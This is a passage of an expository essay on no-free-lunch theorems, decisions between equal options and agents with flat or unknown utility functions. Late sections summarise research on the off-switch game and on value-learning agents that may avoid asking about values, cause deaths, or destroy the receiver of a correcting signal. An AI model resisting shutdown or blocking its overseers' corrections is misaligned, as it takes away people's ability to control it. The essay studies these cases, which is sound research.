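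Wolpert replies that he never claimed real problems are uniformly distributed. He uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool for comparing methods. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), he adds that it isn't enough to point out that the real distribution is non-uniform, because some non-uniform distributions favour one learner, others favour its rival, and the learners tie again when their results are averaged over all distributions.

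Schurz answers that this makes the same assumption one level up, since weighting every distribution of problems equally is equivalent to weighting every problem equally. Wolpert's own proof supports Schurz, because it relies on this symmetry. But Wolpert is right that anyone who recommends a particular learner has to say which problems are more likely, not just that some are.

Which average counts as uniform also depends on what one averages over. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. If every three-day sequence is equally probable, two tasty breakfasts leave the chance of a third at one half. Suppose instead that each day has the same unknown chance of a tasty breakfast, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally probable. Then two tasty breakfasts raise the probability of a third to three quarters. Both assumptions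 are uniform, but only the second allows learning. Wolpert attributed the second assumption to Schurz, who denies having endorsed it and says his argument requires no particular starting distribution.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think many critics conceded too much by trying to prove that the real world is not uniform, when they should have asked Wolpert to justify weighting all problems equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker claim that needs no average. For every learner that relies on data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. In the miniature case, whatever a learner predicts for 100 and 101, the opposite labels are possible, and a learner that always gave those labels would get both right. So no learner of this kind succeeds everywhere, but it doesn't follow that all learners are equally good.

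They also point out that many standard algorithms take both data and a model, which is a set of candidate hypotheses that the user chooses. Learning theory can then show that the algorithm does well relative to whatever model it receives. On this account, the user supplies the bias each time, much as a driver enters a destination into a route planner.

McDermott makes a more practical objection, that the usual theorems apply to collections of problems that stay the same when one shuffles the values among the options, whereas people design algorithms for narrower collections. Montañez and colleagues reply that their results hold for any source of information and don't require this property. That is true, but it also makes the results less discouraging, because where the available information tends to be helpful, a method can have a large positive bias towards the target its user cares about,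 and under Theorem 1 it can then succeed often.

### Simplicity as a reason to favour some problems

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that problems with low-complexity data are more likely. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces them, known as Kolmogorov complexity. Data drawn uniformly at random are almost always incompressible. At most about one string of bits in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. To test real data, they used trained neural networks to compress the labels of several data sets. The labels of the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 compressed too well for a uniform random draw to be a credible explanation.

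Neural networks also favour simple data. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and trained vision networks on them. They proved that the networks would predict new entries well, even though the tables had no spatial structure. GPT-3, an early large language model, was far more likely to generate number sequences with short descriptions than complicated ones. Untrained language models with random weights showed the same tendency.

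One member of that team has since criticised the practical advice people drew from the theorems. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, notes that engineers took them as a reason to build a specialised learner for each kind of problem. The field instead moved towards more general designs, from hand-designed image features to neural networks for particular kinds of data, and then to transformers, a single network design that now handles text, images and much else.

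Wilson recommends learners that can represent almost anything but favour simple solutions. His example is a polynomial with terms up to the fifteenth power and a penalty that increases with the power. It curves only when a straight line would fit the data poorly. On three test problems with varying amounts of data, it did at least as well as both a second-order polynomial and a fifteenth-order one without the penalty.

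This is good evidence against building a new learner for every problem, but it does not contradict the theorems. A general-purpose learner that strongly favours simplicity is still biased, and its performance averaged uniformly over all possible targets would equal that of every other learner. Wolpert had already made this point about Lattimore and Hutter's work, writing that a distribution favouring short programs does make some learners better than others, but that the distribution is an assumption.

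Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of the case for simplicity but ask what makes one description simpler than another, since a pattern with a short description in one language may need a long one in another. They also argue that past success can't justify a choice of bias. If a learner uses old problems to choose a bias for the next one, the whole solution to each old problem becomes a single piece of data. The counting argument then applies again, and the old problems fit every possible next problem equally well.

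Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to evolution as well. In their toy model, each creature has a fixed response to each of 19 possible inputs, and only those that respond correctly to the day's input survive. If the population starts with every possible set of responses in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on a new input on the fourth. Natural selection by itself therefore can't produce the first useful bias. They suggest that real evolution had one from the start, because molecules form simple computing arrangements more readily than complicated ones.

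*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes a similar regress for assumptions in general. A procedure for checking whether assumptions are adequate has to specify what to check and what counts as adequate, so it introduces its own assumptions.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias towards accessible predictors, meaning those that a short program could produce from information one already has. A program containing next year's sports results would predict them perfectly, but it isn't accessible because nobody has a way to find it. They prove that an ideal predictor with this bias can do much worse than a rival only if the rival's code contains information about the data that the ideal predictor lacked. This limits how much worse it can do but doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. It couldn't reliably beat chance on coin tosses, for example. The ideal predictor is also impossible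 to compute, although they cite preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it.

### Learning whom to trust

Schurz tries to justify induction without assuming that the world is simple. He proposes meta-induction, which makes predictions using other predictors' track records. The crudest version copies whichever predictor has done best so far, and it can fail badly. Suppose predictor A is right on odd days and B on even days, and the imitator breaks ties in favour of B. On the first day it follows B and is wrong. A now leads, so it follows A on the second day and is wrong again. The scores are then level and the cycle repeats, so the imitator is always wrong even though each predictor is right half the time.

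Schurz's preferred version combines the predictions instead, giving more weight to methods with better records. In the long run, it does at least as well as the best method available to it, whatever happens. Some methods therefore do better than others without any assumption about which problems are likely, which seems to contradict the theorems. Schurz explains that the uniform distribution assigns zero probability to the infinite sequences in which meta-induction beats inferior methods. These sequences are still possible, and there are uncountably many of them. He argues that we should not dismiss in advance the only worlds in which intelligent prediction could succeed. In the short run, meta-induction can lag slightly behind the best method, which he considers acceptable.

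Wolpert agrees that such guarantees exist and calls them "free lunches", but he denies that they solve Hume's problem. His theorems compare the average performance of two methods taken separately, while these guarantees depend on how the methods' errors are related from one world to another. Scientists usually consider only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them, so they gain little from a guarantee for someone who can update after every observation.

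He also compares a method that relies on good track records with one that relies on bad ones. For every distribution of worlds that favours the first, another favours the second by the same amount. Schurz accepts this but replies that his guarantee covers only methods whose predictions are available to the meta-inductor. With access to those predictions, the meta-inductor will catch up with the other method in any world where that method does best.

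The reply works, but the guarantee is modest. If none of the available methods beats chance, meta-induction might not either. The procedure also needs a score for comparing track records. If its designer counted errors as successes, the same procedure would follow the predictors that were most often wrong.

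## A chooser facing equal options

Buridan's ass is a hungry donkey that stands midway between two equal piles of hay. It has no reason to prefer either pile, so it goes to neither and starves. The story suggests that lacking a preference between two options is enough to stop an agent from acting. Similarly, a learner that answers only when its hypotheses agree gives no answer when they split evenly.

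The idea predates the donkey example. Aristotle, in *On the Heavens*, mentions a man who is equally hungry and thirsty, stands equally far from food and drink, and so cannot move. He was making fun of the theory that the Earth stays put because it has no more reason to move one way than another. The Persian theologian al-Ghazali, writing in the eleventh century, imagined a man who wants a date and may take only one of two identical dates in front of him. Al-Ghazali thought the man would take one, because the will can single out one of two similar things. He wanted this conclusion because he believed that God had created the world at a particular moment, although every available moment was alike. Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher, supposedly used the donkey when discussing the will. Odorowski (2025), in *Leibniz i Clarke*, credits Pierre Bayle's dictionary of 1697 with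 linking the donkey to Buridan.

### Whether a will needs a motive

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued about choices between equal options with Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman who defended Isaac Newton's views. They wrote the ten *Leibniz-Clarke papers* between November 1715 and October 1716.

Leibniz held that every choice needs a reason, so a chooser with no reason to prefer one option over another cannot choose between them. "A mere Will without any Motive, is a Fiction", he wrote in *Mr. Leibnitz's Fourth Paper*. He applied this even to God. If three bodies were perfectly alike, no arrangement of them would be better than another, so God, who does nothing without a reason, would not arrange them and therefore would not create them. If two things were equally good and could not exist together, God would produce neither.

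Leibniz thus accepted that a perfect tie would stop a perfectly wise agent from acting, even if that meant losing something good. He made this easier to believe by denying that perfect ties occur. In the same paper, he recalls an acquaintance who thought he could find two identical leaves and searched the garden at Herrenhausen for a long time without success.

*Dr. Clarke's Fourth Reply* objects that Leibniz treats the mind as a pair of scales. Scales are passive, so equal weights leave them at rest, but an intelligent being can move itself and may have a good reason to act even when it doesn't matter which way it acts.

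Leibniz gave two answers in *Mr. Leibnitz's Fifth Paper*. The first was that every action happens in some particular way, so a person who has a sufficient reason to act must also have a sufficient reason to act in that way. The second was that motives, unlike weights on scales, are part of the mind. They include all of its dispositions to act voluntarily, even inclinations left over from passions or earlier impressions, so the mind has nothing else with which to break a tie. In *Dr. Clarke's Fifth Reply*, Clarke again rejected the comparison with scales and the idea that a mind loses its power to act when two ways of acting seem equally good.

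Leibniz's first answer confuses what explains an action with what favours it. Suppose the ass goes left because a fly lands on its right ear. The fly explains why the ass went left, but it doesn't make the left-hand hay any better. His second answer avoids this problem by counting every disposition to act as a "motive", but that makes it trivially true that nobody acts without a motive.

In *The Liberty of Moral Agents* (1788), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave the more ordinary example of a man who owes a shilling and has two hundred, all worth the same to him and to the person he is paying. The man hands one over without trouble. Reid thought it ridiculous to suppose that he couldn't pay, and equally ridiculous to suppose that the donkey would starve.

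Reid expected Leibniz's followers to answer that the man had chosen the coin because of some motive he hadn't noticed. He replied that they had no evidence of such a motive, and that a man can't be convinced by an argument that never entered his thoughts. He also warned against measuring the strength of a motive by its success, because "the strongest motive wins" then means only that the winning motive wins. Anyone who concludes that the man preferred a particular shilling because he handed it over makes a similar mistake.

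### Picking and choosing

Reid's debtor has a motive for paying, but none for using one shilling instead of another. In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing, which is deciding for reasons, from picking, which is selecting between alternatives when strictly indifferent, as a shopper does when facing a row of identical soup cans. They argue that picking is so common, especially in commercial societies, that life would be much harder if people tried to choose every time.

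In a later summary, Ullmann-Margalit describes a bowl of identical candies from which you may take only one. You are indifferent between the candies, but "you prefer taking one to taking none at all". This last condition solves most of the ass's problem. Let L be eating the left pile, R eating the right pile and N eating neither. With ~ for "is level with" and ≻ for "is better than", the ass's ranking is

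L ~ R ≻ N.

An ass that starves because it can't rank the piles gets the outcome it likes least. Its preferences don't settle which pile to eat, but they rule out standing still. The twelfth-century philosopher Averroes had already made this point in reply to al-Ghazali, saying that the man with the dates prefers taking one to leaving both and doesn't need to prefer either date to the other.

A motivation-free agent has a different ranking:

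L ~ R ~ N.

An agent that is indifferent among all its options has no preference against any of them, including starvation. It has no preference for standing still either, since that is just another option ranked equally with the rest. Buridan's ass is indifferent only between two options within a larger ranking, so its survival is no evidence that an agent with no preferences at all would act.

Buridan's ass shows that an agent can take a particular action without preferring it to every alternative. The ass has a reason to go to one pile of hay or the other, but it may go to the left pile without any reason to choose it over the right one. So even an agent with strong preferences needs something besides those preferences to choose between equally good options.

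Tossing a coin to choose between equal options only moves the tie to an earlier step. Before the toss, someone has to decide which option heads stands for, and nothing favours either assignment.

Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser extend picking to cases in which the options aren't really equal. Someone booking a hotel could compare all the candidates but may save time by picking one. A person may also face two doors with very different things behind them and have no idea which is which, so it is rational to pick a door at random. This person cares a great deal about the outcome and lacks only information. The unbiased learner lacks information too, because its evidence doesn't favor any label over another. An agent can therefore face a tie from ignorance as well as from indifference.

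### What settles a pick

A well-known experiment suggests that an item's position can settle a choice without the person noticing. *Telling More Than We Can Know: Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Pairs further to the right were chosen more often. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* (Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani) gives the percentages as 12, 17, 31 and 40 from left to right.

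When Nisbett and Wilson asked people to explain their answers, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it. The two psychologists had been trying, without success, to influence people through the smell of the garments, and had not planned to study position. They suggested that shoppers may habitually look around before choosing, which would favour the items they see last.

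This weakens Reid's first reply to Leibniz, since unnoticed influences on such selections do exist. But a pair's position gave nobody a reason to think it better. Position worked as a disposition, so Reid could still say that they had no motive for selecting the pair they did.

The stocking experiment is also an imperfect test of picking. Its participants had to say which pair was best, so they probably believed that the pairs differed and that they were choosing. (Philosophers dispute what the experiment implies about self-knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that failing to identify the causes of a decision is different from failing to observe the decision itself.)

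Field studies avoid the question about quality. Nakajima and his co-authors photographed bins of disposable chopsticks in a Japanese university cafeteria and estimated that diners had taken an average of about 66 pairs from the left bin, 86 from the middle and 129 from the right. In three Japanese supermarkets, where they counted the gaps in rows of identical products, the effect of position was much smaller. Shoppers took 54% of items from the right-hand row when there were two rows, and 36% when there were three.

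An earlier American study by Christenfeld found a preference for the middle instead. When a supermarket displayed identical products in three rows, shoppers took 52% of their items from the middle row. With four rows, they took 71% from the middle two. Nakajima and colleagues have no simple explanation for the difference between the countries.

They suspect that handedness matters in their own results, and an experiment from 2009 supports them. Participants entered a mock shop with a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, supposedly for monitoring, and took items from shelves that each held four identical objects. The cuff led them to reach with the other hand without being told to. Those using their right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost position and 8% from the leftmost, while those using their left took 7% from the rightmost and 63% from the leftmost. Participants probably wanted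 a pair of scissors, say, rather than a particular pair, and took the one that was easiest to reach, although a small saving of effort could itself count as a preference.

### Decisions with and without consequences

*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment that compared picking and choosing more directly. The researchers recruited 20 people and analysed data from 18. Participants first rated 50 non-profit organisations by how much they would like to support each with a $1,000 donation. Then, in each of 360 trials, they saw a pair of causes and pressed a key with the left or right hand. In deliberate trials, the key selected the cause that might receive $1,000. In arbitrary trials, each cause might receive $500 whichever key the participant pressed. Lotteries determined which donations the researchers made.

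The participants still liked some causes better than others in the arbitrary trials, but their preferences gave them no reason to press one key instead of the other. Their behaviour reflected this:

| | Deliberate trials | Arbitrary trials |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond | 2.33 seconds | 0.99 seconds |
| Share of presses that matched the earlier ratings | 91% | 52% |
| Average time when the ratings were far apart | 2.13 seconds | 0.98 seconds |
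| Average time when the ratings were close | 2.52 seconds | 1.00 seconds |

A tie slowed the ass, but people responded more than twice as fast when the outcome was the same either way, and whether they liked the two causes about equally made no clear difference to their speed. They seem to have stopped comparing the causes. Their presses weren't completely independent of their preferences, since they matched the ratings slightly more often when the ratings were far apart (54%) than when they were close (49%).

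Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a gradual change in voltage that often precedes a voluntary movement. It was clear before arbitrary presses, but before deliberate ones its average was not reliably different from zero. Individual results were more mixed, with a significant voltage trend in 14 of the 18 participants before arbitrary presses and in 5 before deliberate ones. One of the main statistical tests was inconclusive about whether the signal was absent before deliberate presses, and Maoz and colleagues acknowledge that it may only have been much weaker.

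They explain the difference with a model that keeps two running totals, one for each key. At every moment, each total gets a constant push, loses a fraction of its value and changes by a random amount. The first total to reach a threshold determines the response. For deliberate trials with ratings far apart, the fitted model has a push of 0.23 towards the higher-rated cause and 0.06 towards the other, with a noise setting of 0.08. For the corresponding arbitrary trials, the pushes are 0.24 and 0.21, and the noise setting is 0.22. Because these pushes are nearly equal, random fluctuations determine most of the arbitrary presses.

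In the arbitrary trials, the pushes are nearly equal but remain large. Maoz and colleagues interpret them as an urgency to respond arising from the demands of the task. Participants had agreed to follow instructions, were earning $20 an hour and knew they were supposed to press something. Like the ass, they were indifferent between two options and preferred either to neither.

A closer model of a motivation-free agent would set both pushes to zero. If the other settings for arbitrary trials stayed the same, random fluctuations would still carry one of the totals over the threshold, on average within about seven seconds. This follows from the equations and isn't evidence about unmotivated people, but it illustrates how a system could act without any preference for acting. With less noise or a higher threshold, the system could go a very long time without acting.

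### Why some ties outlast any deadline

The ass might still starve for a reason unrelated to its preferences. In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) showed that a device can take too long to break a tie even when it has a rule for breaking it. He puts the piles at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and Aₜ(x) is the position at time t of an ass that started at x. An ass that starts at a pile stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that Aₜ(x) is continuous in x, meaning that a small enough change in the ass's starting point makes only a small change in its position at time t.

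A continuous quantity can't go from 0 to 1 without taking the values in between. So for every time t, there are starting points from which the ass has not reached either pile by t, even if t is long enough for it to starve. In general, a device that turns a continuously varying input into one of several separate outputs can't be guaranteed to finish by any fixed deadline.

Suppose the piles are 16 metres apart and the ass's distance from the midpoint doubles every minute. If it starts one metre from the middle, it reaches a pile in three minutes. If it starts one millimetre from the middle, it needs about 13 minutes, and at a thousandth of a millimetre, about 23. No time limit is long enough for every starting point, but long delays are rare. An ass that starts at a random point has about one chance in a thousand of still walking after ten minutes, and one in a million after twenty.

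A rule such as "if undecided, go left" doesn't solve the problem, because the ass would have to decide whether it was undecided, and some starting points would leave it stuck between following the rule and not following it. Random disturbances don't help in general either. They make it practically impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but they can also keep up a ball that is about to fall. Lamport allows one escape, in which the ass ignores where it starts and always goes to the left pile. It then has no decision to make, but it will walk past the right pile even when that pile is next to it.

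The problem arises in practice in computer design. A computer regularly checks whether a device such as a keyboard has signalled for attention. If zero volts means "no" and five volts means "yes", a check made while the signal is changing may find 2.5 volts. Some circuits may then treat the signal as "yes" and others as "no", which causes errors. Either answer would do, because it makes little difference whether the computer responds now or one instruction later, but it has to settle on one. Engineers therefore allow extra time for the circuit to settle. In a well-designed circuit, the probability that it has not settled falls exponentially with the time allowed, so a short wait can make this failure less likely than an ordinary breakdown.

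The argument depends on continuity, which no experiment can establish because every measurement has limited precision. Lamport believed that quantum mechanics does not avoid the problem, but he had no general proof. He concluded that a decision may occasionally take much longer than expected. For example, a circuit designed to find the tipping points can keep a device undecided for thousandths of a second, even if the device normally decides within a millionth of a second.

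Lamport thought psychologists had overlooked the same effect in people. In his note on *Buridan's Principle*, he recalls a study whose formula for decision time went to infinity as two alternatives became equal. The formula fitted the data perfectly, but the study's author drew a curve through them with a finite maximum. In Maoz and colleagues' experiment, people took longer over deliberate choices when their ratings of the options were close, which is at least consistent with the direction Lamport expected.

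However hungry the ass is, its starting point could still leave it between the piles for too long. A program that compares two stored numbers avoids the problem, because a computer keeps the voltages for 0 and 1 in separate ranges and doesn't normally read them while they are changing. If the numbers are equal, a rule such as "take the first" can settle the tie within a fixed number of steps.

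## An agent whose utility function is flat or unknown

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest average number, weighting each outcome by its probability. If the utility function is flat, every outcome gets the same number, so all the agent's actions are tied. An agent that knows some outcomes are better than others, but not which ones, can also start with all its actions tied, but unlike the agent with the flat utility function, it has a reason to find out more.

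### Every action is optimal

Suppose an agent assigns the number c to every outcome. If P(o|a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, the expected utility of a is

Σₒ P(o|a) × c = c,

because the probabilities add up to one. The same is true of every other action, so they all maximise expected utility. The theory permits all of them and selects none. Learning more about consequences doesn't help, because it changes only the probabilities, which have no effect on the result. This makes the flat agent a precise model of a motivation-free agent that may know everything about its situation.

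The size of c doesn't matter either. Adding a constant to a utility function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, so c can be set to zero. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy (a rule that gives an action for each situation) is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* mentions this as a nuisance for researchers who try to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, because zero reward is always a possible explanation.

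### What the code does with a tie

A program needs a way to choose an output when its options are tied. In *Frozenlake benchmark*, Pierré trains an agent to cross a grid of ice from the top left to a treasure at the bottom right without falling into holes. The program keeps a table that estimates how much reward each move on each tile will lead to. Every entry starts at zero, so all the moves are tied at first.

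Pierré's program breaks ties at random, so the agent wanders. Many programs use a function called argmax, which finds the position of the largest entry in a list. In NumPy, a widely used Python library, argmax returns the first of any tied entries. The moves are numbered from 0 to 3, in the order left, down, right, up. With all four values tied, an agent that relied on argmax alone would choose left every time, and since it starts at the left edge, it would stay there until the game ended. Pierré had to allow for this when drawing the finished table. According to a comment in the code, tiles where the agent had learned nothing would otherwise get an arrow, because 0 is also a direction.

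The same function can produce inaction. ALE's *Environments*, which lists the controls for a collection of Atari games used to test AI systems, assigns 0 to "NOOP", or no operation. A flat agent that used argmax would do nothing in these games but push left on the ice, because the actions are listed in a different order, even though its utilities are the same in both cases.

Another common method is softmax, which makes better actions more likely without always taking the best. artint.info's *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* gives the probability of an action with estimated value Q as proportional to e^(Q/τ), where τ is called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, an action worth two points less than another comes up about 14% as often. If all the values are equal, so are the probabilities at any temperature, and a flat agent with four moves would make each a quarter of the time. A programmer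 could also tell the agent to act only when some action is worth more than doing nothing, in which case a flat agent would never act.

Hardware can also determine how a tie is broken. The Data APIs standard for numerical libraries requires *argmax* to return the first tied entry, but the version in MindSpore, a machine-learning library, may return a different one on Ascend chips. Moving an agent with a flat utility function to another chip could therefore change what it does. All these tie-breaking rules are dispositions rather than preferences.

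Pierré's agent is not flat, although its table starts that way. The game gives a reward of 1 for reaching the treasure, and the program updates the table after each move by the rule

new entry = old entry + 0.8 × (reward + 0.95 × best entry for the next tile − old entry).

When the agent first stumbles on the treasure, the entry for its last move rises from 0 to 0.8. The next time it reaches the tile before the treasure, the entry for the move that took it there becomes 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 0.61. Value spreads back across the grid this way until the agent has a route. This took about 1,800 games on an 11-by-11 grid, and Pierré found larger grids difficult because the agent may never find a reward to learn from. If the reward were always zero, every entry would stay at zero, and an agent that broke ties randomly would move at random for as long as the program ran.

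### Not knowing which outcomes are good

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, each with a utility of 1 (good) or 0 (bad). The 2⁸ = 256 possible utility functions correspond exactly to Mitchell's 256 generalisations, with "good" and "bad" in place of "positive" and "negative". The agent believes that one of these functions is correct and treats all 256 as equally probable. Each outcome is good under 128 of them and bad under the other 128, so its expected utility is one half. Every action therefore also has an expected utility of one half, even if its outcome is uncertain. This is the closest formal match to the unbiased learner's tied votes.

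As in Mitchell's case, when the agent learns that one outcome is good, it learns nothing about the other seven. But it can still bring about that outcome, for a utility of 1 instead of one half. The unbiased learner has no such option, because it must label whatever instance comes next and can't swap it for one it has already seen.

This gives the agent a reason to ask. Suppose outcomes A and B are available, and the agent can learn both utilities at no cost before it acts. At least one of the two is good in three of the four equally probable combinations, so the agent expects three quarters instead of one half. In fact it needs only one answer. If A is good it takes A, and if A is bad it takes B and hopes for the best, which gives

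½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

Knowing about B as well would add nothing. With all eight outcomes available, three answers would raise the expected utility to 15/16. A flat agent expects utility c both before and after asking, so it has no reason to ask or to avoid asking.

The uniform distribution is open to the same objection here as in the no-free-lunch theorems, but a related result does not depend on averaging. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that if nothing limits how the rewards an agent observes differ from the true ones, every policy risks at least half of the worst possible regret, where regret is the shortfall from the reward the best policy would have earned.

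A simple version of the argument uses utilities of 0 and 1, so that every utility function has an opposite that swaps good and bad outcomes. A policy with expected utility v under one function has expected utility 1 − v under the other. If the agent could have reached a good outcome under either function, the policy falls short of the best score by 1 − v and v respectively, and at least one of these shortfalls is one half or more. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states, only one of which is rewarding. If the agent doesn't know which state is rewarding, it can do no better in the worst case than alternate between them, and it loses half of the available reward in either case.

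An agent that asks about its utility function can escape this limit only if it can assume that the answers are related to the correct function. If the answers could be systematically reversed, asking wouldn't improve the agent's worst case.

### What an agent needs before it asks

An agent with an unknown utility function is still motivated to satisfy the correct function, whatever that turns out to be. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) assumes a robot whose only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. The robot is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Without the objective, learning that people prefer A to B would give the robot no reason to favour A. It also needs the assumption about evidence to know what to learn from.

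A robot that is uncertain about what a human wants can have a reason to let the human switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) considers a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −10 to the human, with equal probability. Acting at once has an expected value of zero, and so does switching off. If the human knows the plan's value and will stop only a bad plan, waiting has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Waiting loses this advantage if the robot is already certain of the plan's value, or if the human decides by tossing a coin. A robot with a flat utility function would have no reason either to protect its off switch or to leave it alone.

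According to LessWrong's *value learning*, Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent could weigh many possible utility functions by their probability. Armstrong builds on this in the paper that contains his remark about blank slates. His agent takes the action a that maximises

Σ_w P(w|e, a) × [ Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u)|w) ].

Here w is a way the world might turn out, e is the evidence so far, u is a possible utility function and C(u) is the claim that u is correct. The bracket is the value of a world averaged over the utility functions that might be correct there. In *value loading*, Dewey illustrates the last term with an AI that trusts its programmers completely. In a world where they have said that cake is better than death, the AI assigns probability 1 to the utility function that ranks cake above death.

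The formula can't produce that last term, so the programmers have to supply it. If they made it uniform over the 256 functions in every possible world, the bracket would equal one half in every world, including those where somebody had told the agent what was good, and the agent would have no reason to ask questions. To learn values, it needs a prior view about which observations bear on them. This view acts as an inductive bias, and the agent needs it in addition to its standing aim. The view comes from the programmers, since Armstrong uses "moral fact" to mean whatever they have made the agent treat as relevant to its morality.

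His main example, borrowed from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, shows that even an agent with both may not want to learn. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It assigns a probability of ½ to only cakes being valuable and ½ to only deaths being valuable. If it acts without asking which is right, baking has an expected utility of 0.5 and killing has 1.5, so it kills. If it asks, it will bake if the answer is "cake" and kill if it is "death". The formula gives asking an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

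A common simplification of the formula reverses this. The agent uses its current values to evaluate what it will do after the answer. The cake is then worth only 0.5 and the deaths 1.5, even after an answer that settles the matter, and asking is worth 1. That is less than the 1.5 for the deaths, so the agent doesn't ask.

The correct formula can also go wrong. Suppose the agent works out in advance that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it still considers both answers equally likely, so killing three people has an expected utility of 1.5. It therefore doesn't ask, and kills three people. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would go to great lengths to hear the same answer.

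Armstrong prevents this with an extra condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. Given any fact, no action may change the probability that the agent expects to assign to a utility function. An agent that knows it would hear "cake" must then value cake already, so it gains nothing by not asking. He observes that such an agent seeks information about values only to make better decisions. If it could not affect the world, it would be indifferent to changes in its own values.

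His paper describes a second design, which somewhat challenges his remark that a blank slate would have no motivation to learn. This agent pursues one utility function until a signal arrives and then switches to another. Compensating terms cancel whatever it would gain or lose from the switch, so it has no reason to block the signal or to seek it. If the first function were flat, the agent would be a blank slate that acquired values without wanting to, and the motive would come from the people who sent the signal. Until the signal arrived, the agent's behaviour would depend on its tie-breaking rule, which might make it destroy the receiver.

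### Curiosity is also a preference

Programmers sometimes give a learning agent a curiosity reward, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states or for meeting observations that it predicted badly. This can look like a way to get an agent moving without giving it a goal. On the frozen lake, a bonus for each new tile would lift some of the table's entries above zero even if there were no treasure, and the agent would have a reason to cross the ice. But the bonus ranks unfamiliar tiles above familiar ones, so it replaces a preference for treasure with a preference for novelty. (Active inference, a theory of behaviour, builds information-seeking into the way an agent evaluates its actions.)

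The agent with an unknown utility function wants information only when it could improve its choice. After one answer about A, no answer about B could have done that, so the agent had no reason to ask. An agent with a bonus for every new answer would ask about B anyway.

Armstrong thinks it might be advisable to give an agent a preference for learning about values early in its life, but he warns that this would upset the balance his condition achieves. An agent that valued having learned its values would sometimes avoid learning more, for example if it expected someone to contradict its earlier teachers and make it less certain.

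### Motivation inferred from behaviour

So far the utility function has been given, but an observer may see only the agent's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for how far that behaviour looks like the pursuit of a given goal. The score measures how much better one can predict the behaviour by assuming that the agent pursues the goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming that every action is equally likely.

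Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right at random. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores log 2, or about 0.69, which is the maximum. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores zero. The measure works well for an agent with a flat utility function that breaks ties at random, because such an agent scores zero for every goal.

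A flat agent that takes the first entry on its list is harder to classify. Suppose the mouse always goes left because "left" comes first. It scores zero for cheese, since it finds the cheese only half the time, but it scores 0.69, the maximum, for the goal of being on the left. An observer would call it perfectly goal-directed, although its utility function doesn't distinguish left from right. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the maximum score for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead.

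A more general result shows how little an observer can infer about an agent's preferences from its behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R, which is what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skill and all its mistakes. An observer who knows the agent's policy π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

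For every policy and every reward function, some planner makes them fit. The proof takes one line, because a planner could ignore the reward and always output π. Consider someone who drinks tea every morning. At least three explanations fit:

- The person wants tea and plans perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid tea and plans perfectly badly.
- The person wants nothing, with a reward of zero for everything, and has a planner that outputs tea-drinking regardless.

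Watching for longer won't help. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Favouring simpler explanations, as some critics of the no-free-lunch theorems did, doesn't help here, because all three explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Any pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour contains enough information to produce the policy, and a little extra code turns the policy into any of the three. Simplicity can't even distinguish a plausible account of what someone wants from its exact opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes very little code and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

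They also argue that the account most people would accept is more complicated than these, because it would have to include every human bias in detail. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim is less secure, as they partly concede by calling it a conjecture. A very complicated account can still be the shortest way to generate something as complicated as human behaviour. Even if the accepted account is the shortest, the point about opposites still holds.

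The result implies that behaviour alone cannot prove whether an agent has preferences. Even purposeful behaviour is consistent with a zero reward, and an agent that behaves aimlessly may prefer to behave exactly that way.

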